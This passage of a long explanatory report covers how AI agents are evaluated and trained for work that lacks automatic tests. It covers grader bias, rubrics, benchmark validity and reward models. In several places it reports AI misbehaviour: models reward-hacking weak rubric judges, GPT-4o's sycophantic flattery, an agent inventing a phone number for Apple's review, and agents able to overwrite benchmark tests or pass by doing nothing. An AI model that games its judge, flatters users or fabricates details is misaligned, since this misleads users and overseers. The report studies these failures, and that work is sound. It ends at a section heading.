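More comparisons don't fix this. With 100 comparisons, the 95% interval around 58% runs from about 48% to 68%. With 10,000, it narrows to between 57% and 59%, which makes the evaluator more confident in a wrong estimate.

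An evaluator who knows the grader's accuracy can correct the result. A grader who is right 70% of the time shrinks every lead to 0.4 of its true size (2 × 0.7 − 1), so dividing a measured lead of 8 points by 0.4 gives the true lead of 20 points. Dividing by 0.4 also makes the margin of error 2.5 times as wide.

Three graders could also judge each pair, with the majority verdict taken as the result. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time, and the true 70% is measured as 61%. Averaging the three verdicts would leave it at 58%.

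It is hard to measure a grader's accuracy without an answer key, but agreement between graders gives a rough estimate. If two graders are each right with probability p and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Leaving ties aside, the 71% agreement between experts in GDPval would mean that each expert is right about 82% of the time. The automated grader agreed with those experts 66% of the time, which would make it right about 75% of the time.

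Experts' true accuracy must vary from pair to pair, though. If they picked the wrong work 18% of the time on every pair, even a model whose work was always worse would win 18% of its comparisons, but GPT-4o won fewer than that. Experts presumably make few mistakes when one piece is much worse and more when the two are close.

Random mistakes pull scores towards 50%, so they can't explain why GPT-5.5 scores so far above it. A bias could.

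### When graders lean one way

Suppose two agents write equally good replies, but one always writes the longer reply and the grader picks the longer reply 60% of the time. The agent with the longer replies will win about 60% of comparisons, and running more comparisons will only make its false lead look more certain. Adding graders won't help either if they all prefer longer replies.

**Length.** An AI judge may not notice that an answer is too long. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 chatbot conversations written to have known strengths and faults. It caught 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. This shows that the judge overlooked padding, but not that it rewarded padding. Some benchmarks try to remove any advantage that longer answers have. Artificial Analysis, for example, adjusts scores for length on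 HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions.

The judge's scores were also too high overall, averaging 0.17 above the reference scores on a scale from 0 to 1. This does little harm to a ranking if it raises every model's score equally, but it could make an agent look ready for customers when it isn't.

Style may also have swayed GDPval's experts. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) suggests that neat layout impressed them, because models did better on slides and spreadsheets than on plain text. That is plausible, but the plain-text tasks also came from different occupations, which could explain the gap. Layout is often part of the job anyway. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to check its formatting and avoid wordiness, among other instructions, its win rate rose by five percentage points, partly because it stopped producing PDFs with black squares.

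It is harder to tell whether an AI judge is rewarding style or substance. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol. We can't tell from the rating alone whether Astra did less thorough work or the judges preferred more elaborate documents.

A judge that can't check a claim has to rely mostly on how the claim is presented. In AA-Briefcase, a test of long business projects, the judge that applies the rubric can't open the sources a document cites. Artificial Analysis instructs it to consider whether a citation is present, specific and well formed, so a confident report with invented but precise-looking citations could pass this check. For a separate test of legal work, Artificial Analysis compares each document with its sources and gives no credit if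 it finds a serious fabrication.

OpenAI's automated grader, built on GPT-5, agreed less with experts when grading the stronger OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers, but lower agreement alone doesn't show whether the grader favoured or penalised those models.

The first version of GDPval-AA used a single judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis has since switched to panels. In AA-Briefcase, judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share the pairwise comparisons, with one judge deciding each. A judge's preference therefore affects only some of the comparisons, but the other judges can't overrule it in those. If every judge favoured its own company's models, those three companies would still have a small advantage over Meta,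 which has no judge on the panel.

Many AI judges also change their choice when the same two answers appear in the opposite order. The newsletter writer Doroshenko lists results from an April 2026 test of 27 models, in which even the steadiest model changed its choice 19.8% of the time. This is the easiest bias to remove, because the evaluator can ask twice, once in each order, and average the results. A preference for long or confident answers is harder to remove, because the evaluator can't change an answer's length without changing the rest of the answer.

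### What a rubric gains and loses

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, distinguishes three levels of detail. A holistic rubric has a single overall score, such as for how good the kettle reply is. An analytic rubric has separate scores for qualities such as clarity and accuracy. An atomic rubric consists only of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply states that the customer will get $45.

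With the more detailed versions, evaluators can see why a reply lost points and which criteria graders can't apply consistently. Rao and Callison-Burch built software that sends the AI judge a separate request for each criterion, so that a reply's high score for accuracy is less likely to raise its score for clarity.

Their software combines the answers with weights, which can be negative. Suppose the rubric for the kettle reply gives 5 points for paying the refund, 3 for stating the amount and 1 for apologising, and takes away 4 for promising something the shop doesn't offer. A reply that pays the refund and states the amount, but doesn't apologise and makes a false promise, scores:

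(5 + 3 − 4) / 9 = 44%

The arithmetic is exact, but someone had to decide that a false promise cancels out four apologies. If a manager set the penalty at 8, the same reply would score zero.

The rule for combining criteria can affect a score as much as the quality of the work does. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long documents, has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis reported that the best model in September, GPT-6 Astra, got credit for 33.2% of tasks. With about 13 criteria per task, a model that met each criterion 92% of the time would get credit for about a third of tasks if its failures were independent. Readers could judge the same work very differently depending on which percentage they saw.

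Requiring an answer to meet every criterion also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly failed 2% of the criteria that an answer had met, a perfect model would get credit for only about 77% of tasks.

AI judges make more mistakes than that, even with clear criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash mark answers from a college chemistry exam, using yes-or-no criteria that human markers had already applied. It agreed with the markers on 78.0% of the criteria, or 80.7% after seeing five marked examples. An older, smaller model that other researchers had trained for this marking reached 86.8%.

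The judge was less accurate on matters of degree. In the 100 chatbot conversations, it matched the reference answer on factual accuracy 87% of the time. For qualities such as helpfulness and naturalness, it chose the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time, although it was usually within one level. The conversations and most of the reference answers were synthetic, so results could differ for real conversations.

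Two judges with the same rubric can also disagree about which system is better. Rao and Callison-Burch compared research agents from Google and OpenAI on 65 questions:

| Judge | Google's agent | OpenAI's agent | Is the difference clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.2% | 62.0% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% | 77.1% | No |

An earlier study with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the judge had put OpenAI's agent slightly ahead, by 70.3% to 69.3%. Google's judge gave Google's agent a smaller lead than Anthropic's judge did, so there is no sign of bias toward agents from a judge's own company. The two newer judges disagreed on 28% of the criteria about critical analysis, but on about 15% of those about listing items or covering a topic in depth.

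When a rubric replaces an expert's direct comparison, the biggest loss is the preferences nobody wrote down. The kettle rubric above has no criterion for sarcasm, so a sarcastic reply could get full marks. An expert comparing two replies would probably notice the sarcasm, even without having thought of it beforehand. Spangher and colleagues' estimates, described earlier, suggest that these unwritten preferences are a bigger problem in creative writing than in code.

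### A hard case: judging research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested AI judges on choosing between proposals for AI safety research, a task that experts find difficult. They work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers worked on each question. They scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

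Before discussion, the researchers agreed about which proposal was better only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Discussion alone didn't help, as their revised scores agreed with those of the pair that hadn't taken part in it 49% of the time. But agreement was 68% among judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about after discussion, as Baig and colleagues report in the full paper.

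They built the benchmark from these confident judgements, keeping only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. To estimate how well a person would do, they took a score for each proposal from a researcher in the other discussion pair. These scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time, rising to 83% for the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

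The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so Fable's result was barely distinguishable from chance, and the other models' results were not distinguishable from it.

But Fable's mistakes weren't all random. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. To average 60% overall, it must have got only about 4 right of the other 18, where both answered the same question. Guessing would have got about nine. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, even though both the researchers and the models had been told not to focus on that. When the question was hidden, the models scored 17 percentage points higher on those 18 pairs, which is only about three more pairs right.

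Being good at other work didn't seem to help models much on TASTE. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, though they were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. The lowest-scoring model got about 41%, which could easily be bad luck on so few pairs, but a bias like Fable's could also cause it.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* reasonably objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to think. The researchers spent about 10 minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models couldn't search the web. The benchmark measures whether a model can predict a researcher's fairly quick opinion, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which opinions were right.

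### Are disagreeing experts making mistakes?

It is tempting to treat disagreement as error, which more careful experts would avoid. But experts may also disagree because there is no single right answer. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement:

| Cause | Share | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
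| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer proposal |
| It was unclear how closely the proposal had to answer the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| One didn't know about earlier research | 9% | Background reading |
| They made different predictions, for example about whether a method would work | 23% | Doing the research |
| They valued importance, novelty or practicality differently | 21% | Perhaps nothing |
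| Other reasons | 19% | Unclear |

The first four causes make up 37% of the disagreements, and better preparation could remove many of them. Disagreements that come from different predictions are harder to deal with because, although there may be a right answer, nobody knows it yet, just as the shop owner doesn't know in advance which email will bring in more profit. The differences in values are the best evidence that some disagreement isn't caused by error.

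So both explanations are partly right, at least for research proposals, though their relative importance probably differs for other work. METR's maintainers, who rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, might agree more if they shared a style guide. But two managers may disagree about how apologetic a shop should sound even when they fully understand each other.

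TASTE keeps only the pairs that experts feel sure about, which makes its answer key more trustworthy. But this also removes many of the close decisions people would most like advice on, so a high score wouldn't show that a model could help with those.

The explanation also determines whether it makes sense to correct for noise. Suppose 60 out of 100 customers prefer a reply that begins with an apology, and the other 40 want to hear about the refund first. If an evaluator assumed that each customer picked the better reply only 70% of the time, the earlier correction would raise the apology's score from 60% to 75%. The correction would treat many of the other 40 as mistaken, even though they had only said what they liked.

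## How should a benchmark be built for work that has no test?

A benchmark for work that has no test should combine several checks, because no single check is good enough. Most developers instead build benchmarks for work they can check automatically, which gives a lopsided picture of what AI can do.

*Gym-Anything* (2026) turns ordinary software into test environments for agents. Like Terminal-Bench, it excludes subjective requests, such as "make a good presentation", from its long tasks. That is sensible for one benchmark, but if nearly all benchmarks do the same, there will be plenty of scores for programming and very few for managing a team.

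This seems to have happened. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, with a US government database of 1,016 occupations. A language model matched a sample of about 10,000 tasks to kinds of work, and human annotators agreed with it about 90% of the time. Computer and mathematical work dominated the benchmarks, though it accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Other fields got very little attention even though people do most of their work on computers:

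| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Dealing with other people, which is most of customer service, also got little coverage. Wang and colleagues blame "methodological convenience", since developers prefer tasks with clear instructions and easily checked results. That is probably a large part of the reason, but the comparison can't show the cause. Benchmark developers also know more about programming than law, and legal and management documents are often confidential.

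Counting benchmarks can make coverage look better than it is. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) sorted 452 public benchmarks into 41 kinds of work activity and found none for 17 of the activities, all physical or managerial. "Assisting and Caring for Others" had 21 benchmarks, but many were versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. One of the two benchmarks for "Developing Objectives and Strategies" was the bar exam for American lawyers.

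### Does the score measure the right thing?

A benchmark has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the ability it is meant to measure. IFEval, a widely used test of whether models follow instructions, shows how a benchmark can fall short of this. It uses 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as word limits and forbidden letters. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) point out in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* that a model could write nonsense and still pass, as long as it avoided commas and the letter "c".

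In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most of the papers defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or margins of error to compare results, and only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the right thing.

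The choice of tasks can also make a score misleading. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark built from the questions of a no-calculator mathematics contest. The contest's question writers chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can handle numbers that are harder to calculate with.

These percentages are rough because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside these conferences, and it ends before many of today's agent benchmarks appeared.

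Zhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of validity in agent benchmarks. A benchmark has task validity if agents with the relevant ability can solve its tasks and agents without it can't. It has outcome validity if passing the check means the agent completed the task. The airline tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing lacked task validity, and the weak tests in SWE-bench lacked outcome validity.

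Zhu and colleagues turned these ideas into a checklist and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. For example:

- SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. An agent could overwrite them without the password and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.
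- KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, varied the numbers it fed to each program but not the size or layout of the data. This made the share of correct programs look 31 percentage points too high.
- OSWorld, which tests agents on everyday computer tasks, relied on live websites. Changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section and lowered one agent's score there by 28 points.

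Some flaws mattered much less. In WebArena, a test of using websites, they added at most 5.2 points.

A check can also cover only part of what a task asks for. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from the programming benchmark APEX-SWE that asks an agent to write a script that uploads a list of users. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file with the list. An agent could upload invented users and pass. In 13 of the 25 public tasks of this kind, work with altered data could pass every test.

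Hua and colleagues suggest a rule for anything the score doesn't check. If the task's instructions or the benchmark's claims include it, the developers should add a check or claim less. If it belongs only to the wider job, they can leave it out but should tell readers what the benchmark doesn't cover.

### What companies do now

Most companies that use agents seem to rely on people to check them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams, but its main survey results cover only the 86 systems that were in use or in a pilot. Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluated such a system, 74% used human checks, 52% used AI judges and 42% used fixed rules. With so few answers, each figure could be off by 15 points or more.

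Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no benchmark and relied on methods such as A/B tests and user feedback. In the survey, only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with the software or people it might replace, and 26% said there was no meaningful comparison.

Pan and colleagues found that quick automatic checks were rare outside coding. A team with an AI agent for insurance, for example, might learn of a mistake only when it led to a financial loss or delayed a patient's approval. The respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks, and practice may have changed since the survey ended in October 2025.

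### Designing an evaluation for cancellations

Suppose a coffee subscription company wants an AI agent to handle cancellations. The agent could raise the obvious score, the share of customers who agree to stay, by wearing people down.

The company therefore has to decide whose interests count. Customers who have made up their minds want to leave quickly, while others would be happier with a pause or a smaller order if they knew about it. The company wants to keep its income, and its staff will have to deal with the agent's mistakes. The company can't use a benchmark to decide how to weigh these interests, but it can write down its decision before it sees any results. For example, it might allow one offer per customer and count a customer who stays as a success only if they still want the subscription six months later.

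The law may settle part of this. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a "click-to-cancel" rule in 2024 that would have required companies to make canceling a subscription no harder than signing up. According to Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026), a federal appeals court struck it down because the FTC hadn't completed a required analysis, but the FTC still brings cases under older laws. New York City's own version took effect in October 2026, according to TechSpot's *New York City's click-to-cancel rule takes effect* (2026).

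Next, the company lists outcomes that it will never accept:

- The agent tells a customer that it has cancelled a subscription that is still active.
- The customer pays for another month after the cancellation date.
- The agent cancels the wrong subscription, or acts before confirming who the customer is.
- The agent makes a second offer after the customer has refused the first.
- The agent promises a discount that doesn't exist.

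Any one of these fails the whole conversation, however polite the agent was. A program can check the first three from the company's records. It can also check most offers if the agent has to make them through a tool that logs each one, but an AI judge would still need to look for offers the agent made only in its messages.

The company then needs test cases. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and including both cases where an action would be right and cases where it would be wrong. Some simulated customers should therefore want to cancel, some to pause, and some only to know why the price went up. With this mix, an agent would fail if it canceled every subscription or did nothing.

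After each conversation, a program compares the company's records with the correct result. The checklist from Zhu and colleagues recommends accepting every correct end state. For example, if the policy allows both, the agent could cancel today with a refund or at the end of the month the customer has paid for. The checklist also recommends including records the agent has no reason to edit, so that the program can detect accidental changes.

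The answer key will still miss some good solutions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench after finding a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result. For similar reasons, Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of steps. That is good advice for most of the conversation, but the agent must confirm who the customer is before it cancels anything, so the program should check the order of those two steps and allow the rest in any order.

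AI judges can grade some of the work that has no test without deciding most of the score. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor to OSWorld with longer and harder tasks, each task has about 27 checkpoints, and AI judges account for 11.53% of the total score. The judges answer yes-or-no questions. The developers first tested them on correct results and on wrong results that were easy to mistake for correct.

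### Bringing in people

Programs can't tell whether an offer was helpful or pushy, so experts should read a sample of the conversations. The company has its staff deal with some of the same simulated customers, removes names and other clues to who handled each conversation, and mixes the staff's conversations with the agent's. The grades for the staff's conversations show how strict the experts are, as the grades for human patches did in METR's study of maintainers.

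If the experts accept 160 of the agent's 200 conversations and 90 of the staff's 100, the agent is 10 percentage points behind, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Some of the graders should come from outside the company, for example from a consumer advice service. The company should report the outside graders' verdicts separately, because an average would hide any disagreement about how hard an agent may try to keep a customer.

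The simulated customers also need testing, since they may be more patient than real people. The company could recruit people to play the same customers, giving each a prepaid subscription and letting them keep the refund if they cancel, so that they have money at stake. It should compare success rates with recruits and simulated customers task by task, because when people replaced simulated users in τ-bench, large differences on individual tasks did not show in the average.

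The company's records of past cancellations will show how often customers accept an offer, which recruits with a reason to cancel won't. If the simulated customers accept offers much more or less often than the records show, they can still be used to test whether the agent cancels correctly, but not how persuasive it is.

Finally, the company runs a randomised trial. It sends 5,000 real cancellation requests to the agent and 5,000 to staff, and lets any customer ask for a person. Customers who switch from the agent to a person still count in the agent's group, because otherwise the agent could improve its results by handing over its angriest customers.

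Suppose 20% of the staff's customers and 26% of the agent's agree to stay, a difference of 300 customers. Six months later, 15% of each group still subscribes, so the agent only delayed the 300 cancellations. If the delay averaged two months, those customers paid $12,000 for subscriptions they had asked to end. The company's accounts would show this as income, but the agent failed by the standard the company wrote down at the start.

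A trial of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point difference in the share of people who still subscribe. That is much easier than measuring the effect of the shop's email, because staying is far more common among these customers than buying was among the shop's subscribers.

Each layer of the evaluation has different strengths and costs:

| Layer | What it catches | What it costs | What still escapes |
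|---|---|---|---|
| Rules against forbidden outcomes | False confirmations, wrong charges, repeated offers | Some engineering, then very little per conversation | Any harm that nobody thought to list |
| Checks of records and policy | Unfinished cancellations, accidental changes | Writing and correcting the answer keys | Rudeness and pressure |
| Blind expert grading | Pushy offers, confusing explanations | About 100 hours, if two experts spend ten minutes on each of 300 conversations | Rare failures: 200 agent conversations have an 82% chance of missing one that happens once in 1,000 |
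| Comparison with real customers | Results that hold only in simulation | Recruits, subscriptions and staff time | Problems of customers unlike the recruits |
| Randomised trial | Delayed cancellations, later complaints, lost income | Six months, and perhaps worse service for 5,000 people | The reason for a difference, and regret that customers never mention |

Anthropic compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, because one slice may cover the holes in another. This works only if the layers miss different errors. If the company's policy denies a refund that the law requires, the rules, the answer key and the company's own experts could all approve an agent that refuses it.

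The company also has to keep checking the agent after the trial, since a new model or revised instructions could change its behaviour. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed have an AI judge send doubtful cases to experts, who also check a random sample of the cases the judge was confident about.

### Can small checks capture good judgement?

Suppose a customer writes that the subscription belonged to their father, who has just died. The agent confirms the customer's identity, offers half price for three months, accepts the refusal, cancels the subscription and sends a confirmation. It passes every automatic check, but a considerate member of staff would have skipped the offer. The company could add a rule about bereavement, but it would need others for customers who have lost their job or gone into hospital, whereas a skilled agent would notice when the usual procedure doesn't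 fit.

This is a serious problem for a benchmark made only of small checks. Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI warn that splitting a rubric into the smallest possible criteria makes it worse. They recommend using the smallest meaningful criteria, and having the rubric's author first restate what the user wants and why. In their example, someone fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish asks for help with their Spanish. A rubric based on too literal a reading of the request would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary.

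For the coffee company, one criterion could be whether the agent responded sensibly to the customer's reason for leaving. This would work better than separate points for apologising, mentioning the reason and suggesting an alternative, because an agent could do all three and still be tactless.

The experts should also judge each conversation as a whole before they see the results of the automatic checks. Suppose 170 of the agent's 200 conversations pass every check, but the experts reject 17 of those. The checks then miss something important in 10% of the conversations that pass, and the company can read those 17 to find out what. Some may reveal the need for a new criterion, while others may involve situations too unusual for a rule, which the agent should probably hand to a person.

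Judgement matters even more in longer jobs. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving an agent a few long, real tasks and studying closely what it does. In the first experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, with only one avoidable intervention from a person. A check for whether the app was published would have recorded a success, but the researchers found in the agent's logs that it had made up a phone number for Apple's review process. The experiment cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent on checking whether Apple had finished its review.

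The coffee company could similarly let the agent run the whole cancellation desk for a week and have experienced staff read everything it did. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a few runs aren't enough to rank agents reliably or show how often they succeed. The staff might find poor judgement that the checks had missed, but the company would still need the checks to notice if next month's version started charging people after they had cancelled.

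## How are agents trained when no test exists, and what goes wrong?

No program can test a reply to an angry customer and return 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. For work like this, developers mostly get the reward from a reward model trained on people's preferences, or from an AI judge that scores each answer against a rubric.

Both methods let a model practise work that has no test. But a judge's mistakes do more harm in training than in a benchmark, where they make a score less accurate. In training, the model learns to produce more of whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

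### Training on what people prefer

A company could build a reward model for complaints the way Meta did for ads, but train it on people's choices between pairs of replies instead of on clicks. Those choices don't record why people preferred a reply. If the better replies also tended to be longer, the model may learn to score length instead of quality. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) list length, formatting and annotators' biases among the superficial features that reward models pick up. They also point out that the method needs many comparisons.

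Ratings from users can cause problems too. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, far too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. For example, a user told that their plan to quit their job is brilliant may well give a thumbs-up that evening, but nobody collects another rating from them six months later.

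A faulty reward can also affect behaviour outside the setting where developers applied it. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins surprisingly often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the cause was a reward used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as everywhere else. The habit then spread to other personalities through later training.

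OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that employees noticed how often it mentioned goblins as soon as they tested it. The problem was easier to find because "goblin" is an easy word to notice and count. A reward that slightly favoured replies overstating what a shop will do for its customers might have taken much longer to find.

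### Using a rubric as the reward

With a rubric, developers can at least write down what they want to reward. Gunjal and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, trained a model this way:

1. They collected about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions, with reference answers.
2. A language model read each question and its reference answer, then wrote a rubric with seven or eight criteria on average. It labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
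3. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, answered each question 16 times.
4. GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, scored the answers using the rubric.
5. GRPO, the method described earlier for coding agents, made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood has become dangerously acidic. Under its rubric, an answer earns points for using the right formula, recommending a safe dose over the first four hours, and explaining why a doctor should correct only part of the problem at first. A good answer can be worded in many ways, so a program that looked for one exact answer wouldn't work.

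Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of calculating the reward. In one, the judge decided whether the answer met each criterion, and a program added up the weights. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. The single mark worked better. Training on it produced HealthBench scores up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on marks from a judge that had no rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%.

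Reference answers were responsible for much of the benefit. In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on some HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others:

| What the judge had when it set the reward | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the model's answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that an AI wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
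| A rubric that an AI wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

The AI's rubrics were about as useful as human-written ones when the AI had a good answer to work from. Without one, its rubrics were barely better than giving the judge only the reference answer.

GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the main HealthBench test, so part of the 31% gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The smaller gain on the multiple-choice questions is more convincing because those questions have fixed answers. The study covers only single answers to questions, so it doesn't show that rubrics can train an agent to handle a complaint over ten messages while using a refund tool.

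Developers can combine tests and rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a test is effectively a rubric with one criterion. Chen and colleagues describe work in which a mixture of the two beat either alone.

### When the arithmetic favours a forbidden promise

A rubric can reward the wrong reply even if the judge makes no mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a general formula for the reward:

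reward = (weights of good criteria met + weights of bad criteria avoided) / all weights

The formula ignores the minus signs on the bad criteria, so the result always falls between 0 and 1.

Suppose the rubric for a complaint reply has a weight of 5 for offering the correct refund, 3 for explaining when the money will arrive, 2 for apologising and −4 for promising something the shop doesn't offer, such as free repairs for life. Ignoring the minus sign, the weights add up to 14.

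| Reply | Good criteria met | Promise avoided | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does everything right | 10 | 4 | 14/14 = 100% |
| Meets all three good criteria but makes the promise | 10 | 0 | 10/14 = 71% |
| Offers the correct refund and nothing else | 5 | 4 | 9/14 = 64% |
| Is blank | 0 | 4 | 4/14 = 29% |

The reply with the forbidden promise scores one point higher than the careful one, so training favours the promise. The shop would surely prefer the careful reply, because the shop can add an apology later but may have to honour the promise.

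GRPO can turn this small difference into a strong training signal. If four of the model's eight attempts make the promise and four are merely careful, the mean reward is 9.5/14 and the standard deviation is 0.5/14. The promises get an advantage of +1 and the careful replies −1, the same as if four attempts had passed a test and four had failed. Training would favour the perfect reply most of all, but only if the model sometimes wrote it, because training can only reinforce replies that the model already produces.

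The shop could increase the penalty. With a weight of −6, the reply with the promise would score 10/16 and the careful reply 11/16. The shop could also give zero to any reply that makes the promise, as the coffee company did with outcomes it would never accept. This is safer, but if the model made the promise in all eight attempts, every attempt would score zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

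### How a model learns to satisfy a weak judge

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, several of whom worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested how much of the improvement from rubric training is real. They trained another small Qwen model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, had agreed with a panel of much better models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, had agreed with the panel on 92% of both.

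The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge now marked as met but hadn't at the previous check. They counted a new mark as wrong only if all three panel models rejected it.

| Subject and judge | Share of new credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
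| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, strong judge | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of what the model had "just learned" in medicine was wrong, according to the panel. Larger models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

The judge's chance errors may explain some of the rise. Once a model has learned most of what it can, real improvements become rare, so these errors make up more of the new credits. But chance errors come and go, so they would leave the training score roughly flat. With the weak judge, the training score kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off.

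The problem also appeared on HealthBench, which was not used in training. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end of training.

In 36% of their errors, the judges accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. If the criterion was "gives the amount and date of the refund", for instance, a judge might accept a reply that gave only the amount. In another 35%, they gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in 29% they accepted something too vague or slightly different from what the criterion required. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

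In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known flaw in an otherwise normal judge because nobody could be certain of an answer's true quality. In one experiment, answers containing self-praise received extra reward. The researchers could then compare the reward with and without the bonus.

The model learned to exploit the planted flaw in six of eight experiments. Training on health questions with the judge's bonus for self-praise lowered its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

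Models exploited a flaw in the judge sooner when the behaviour the flaw rewarded also tended to appear in good answers, because ordinary training was already making that behaviour more common. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) could predict which flaw a model would exploit first by multiplying how often the model already produced the behaviour by how often the judge wrongly accepted it.

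### When the judge is right but the rubric is incomplete

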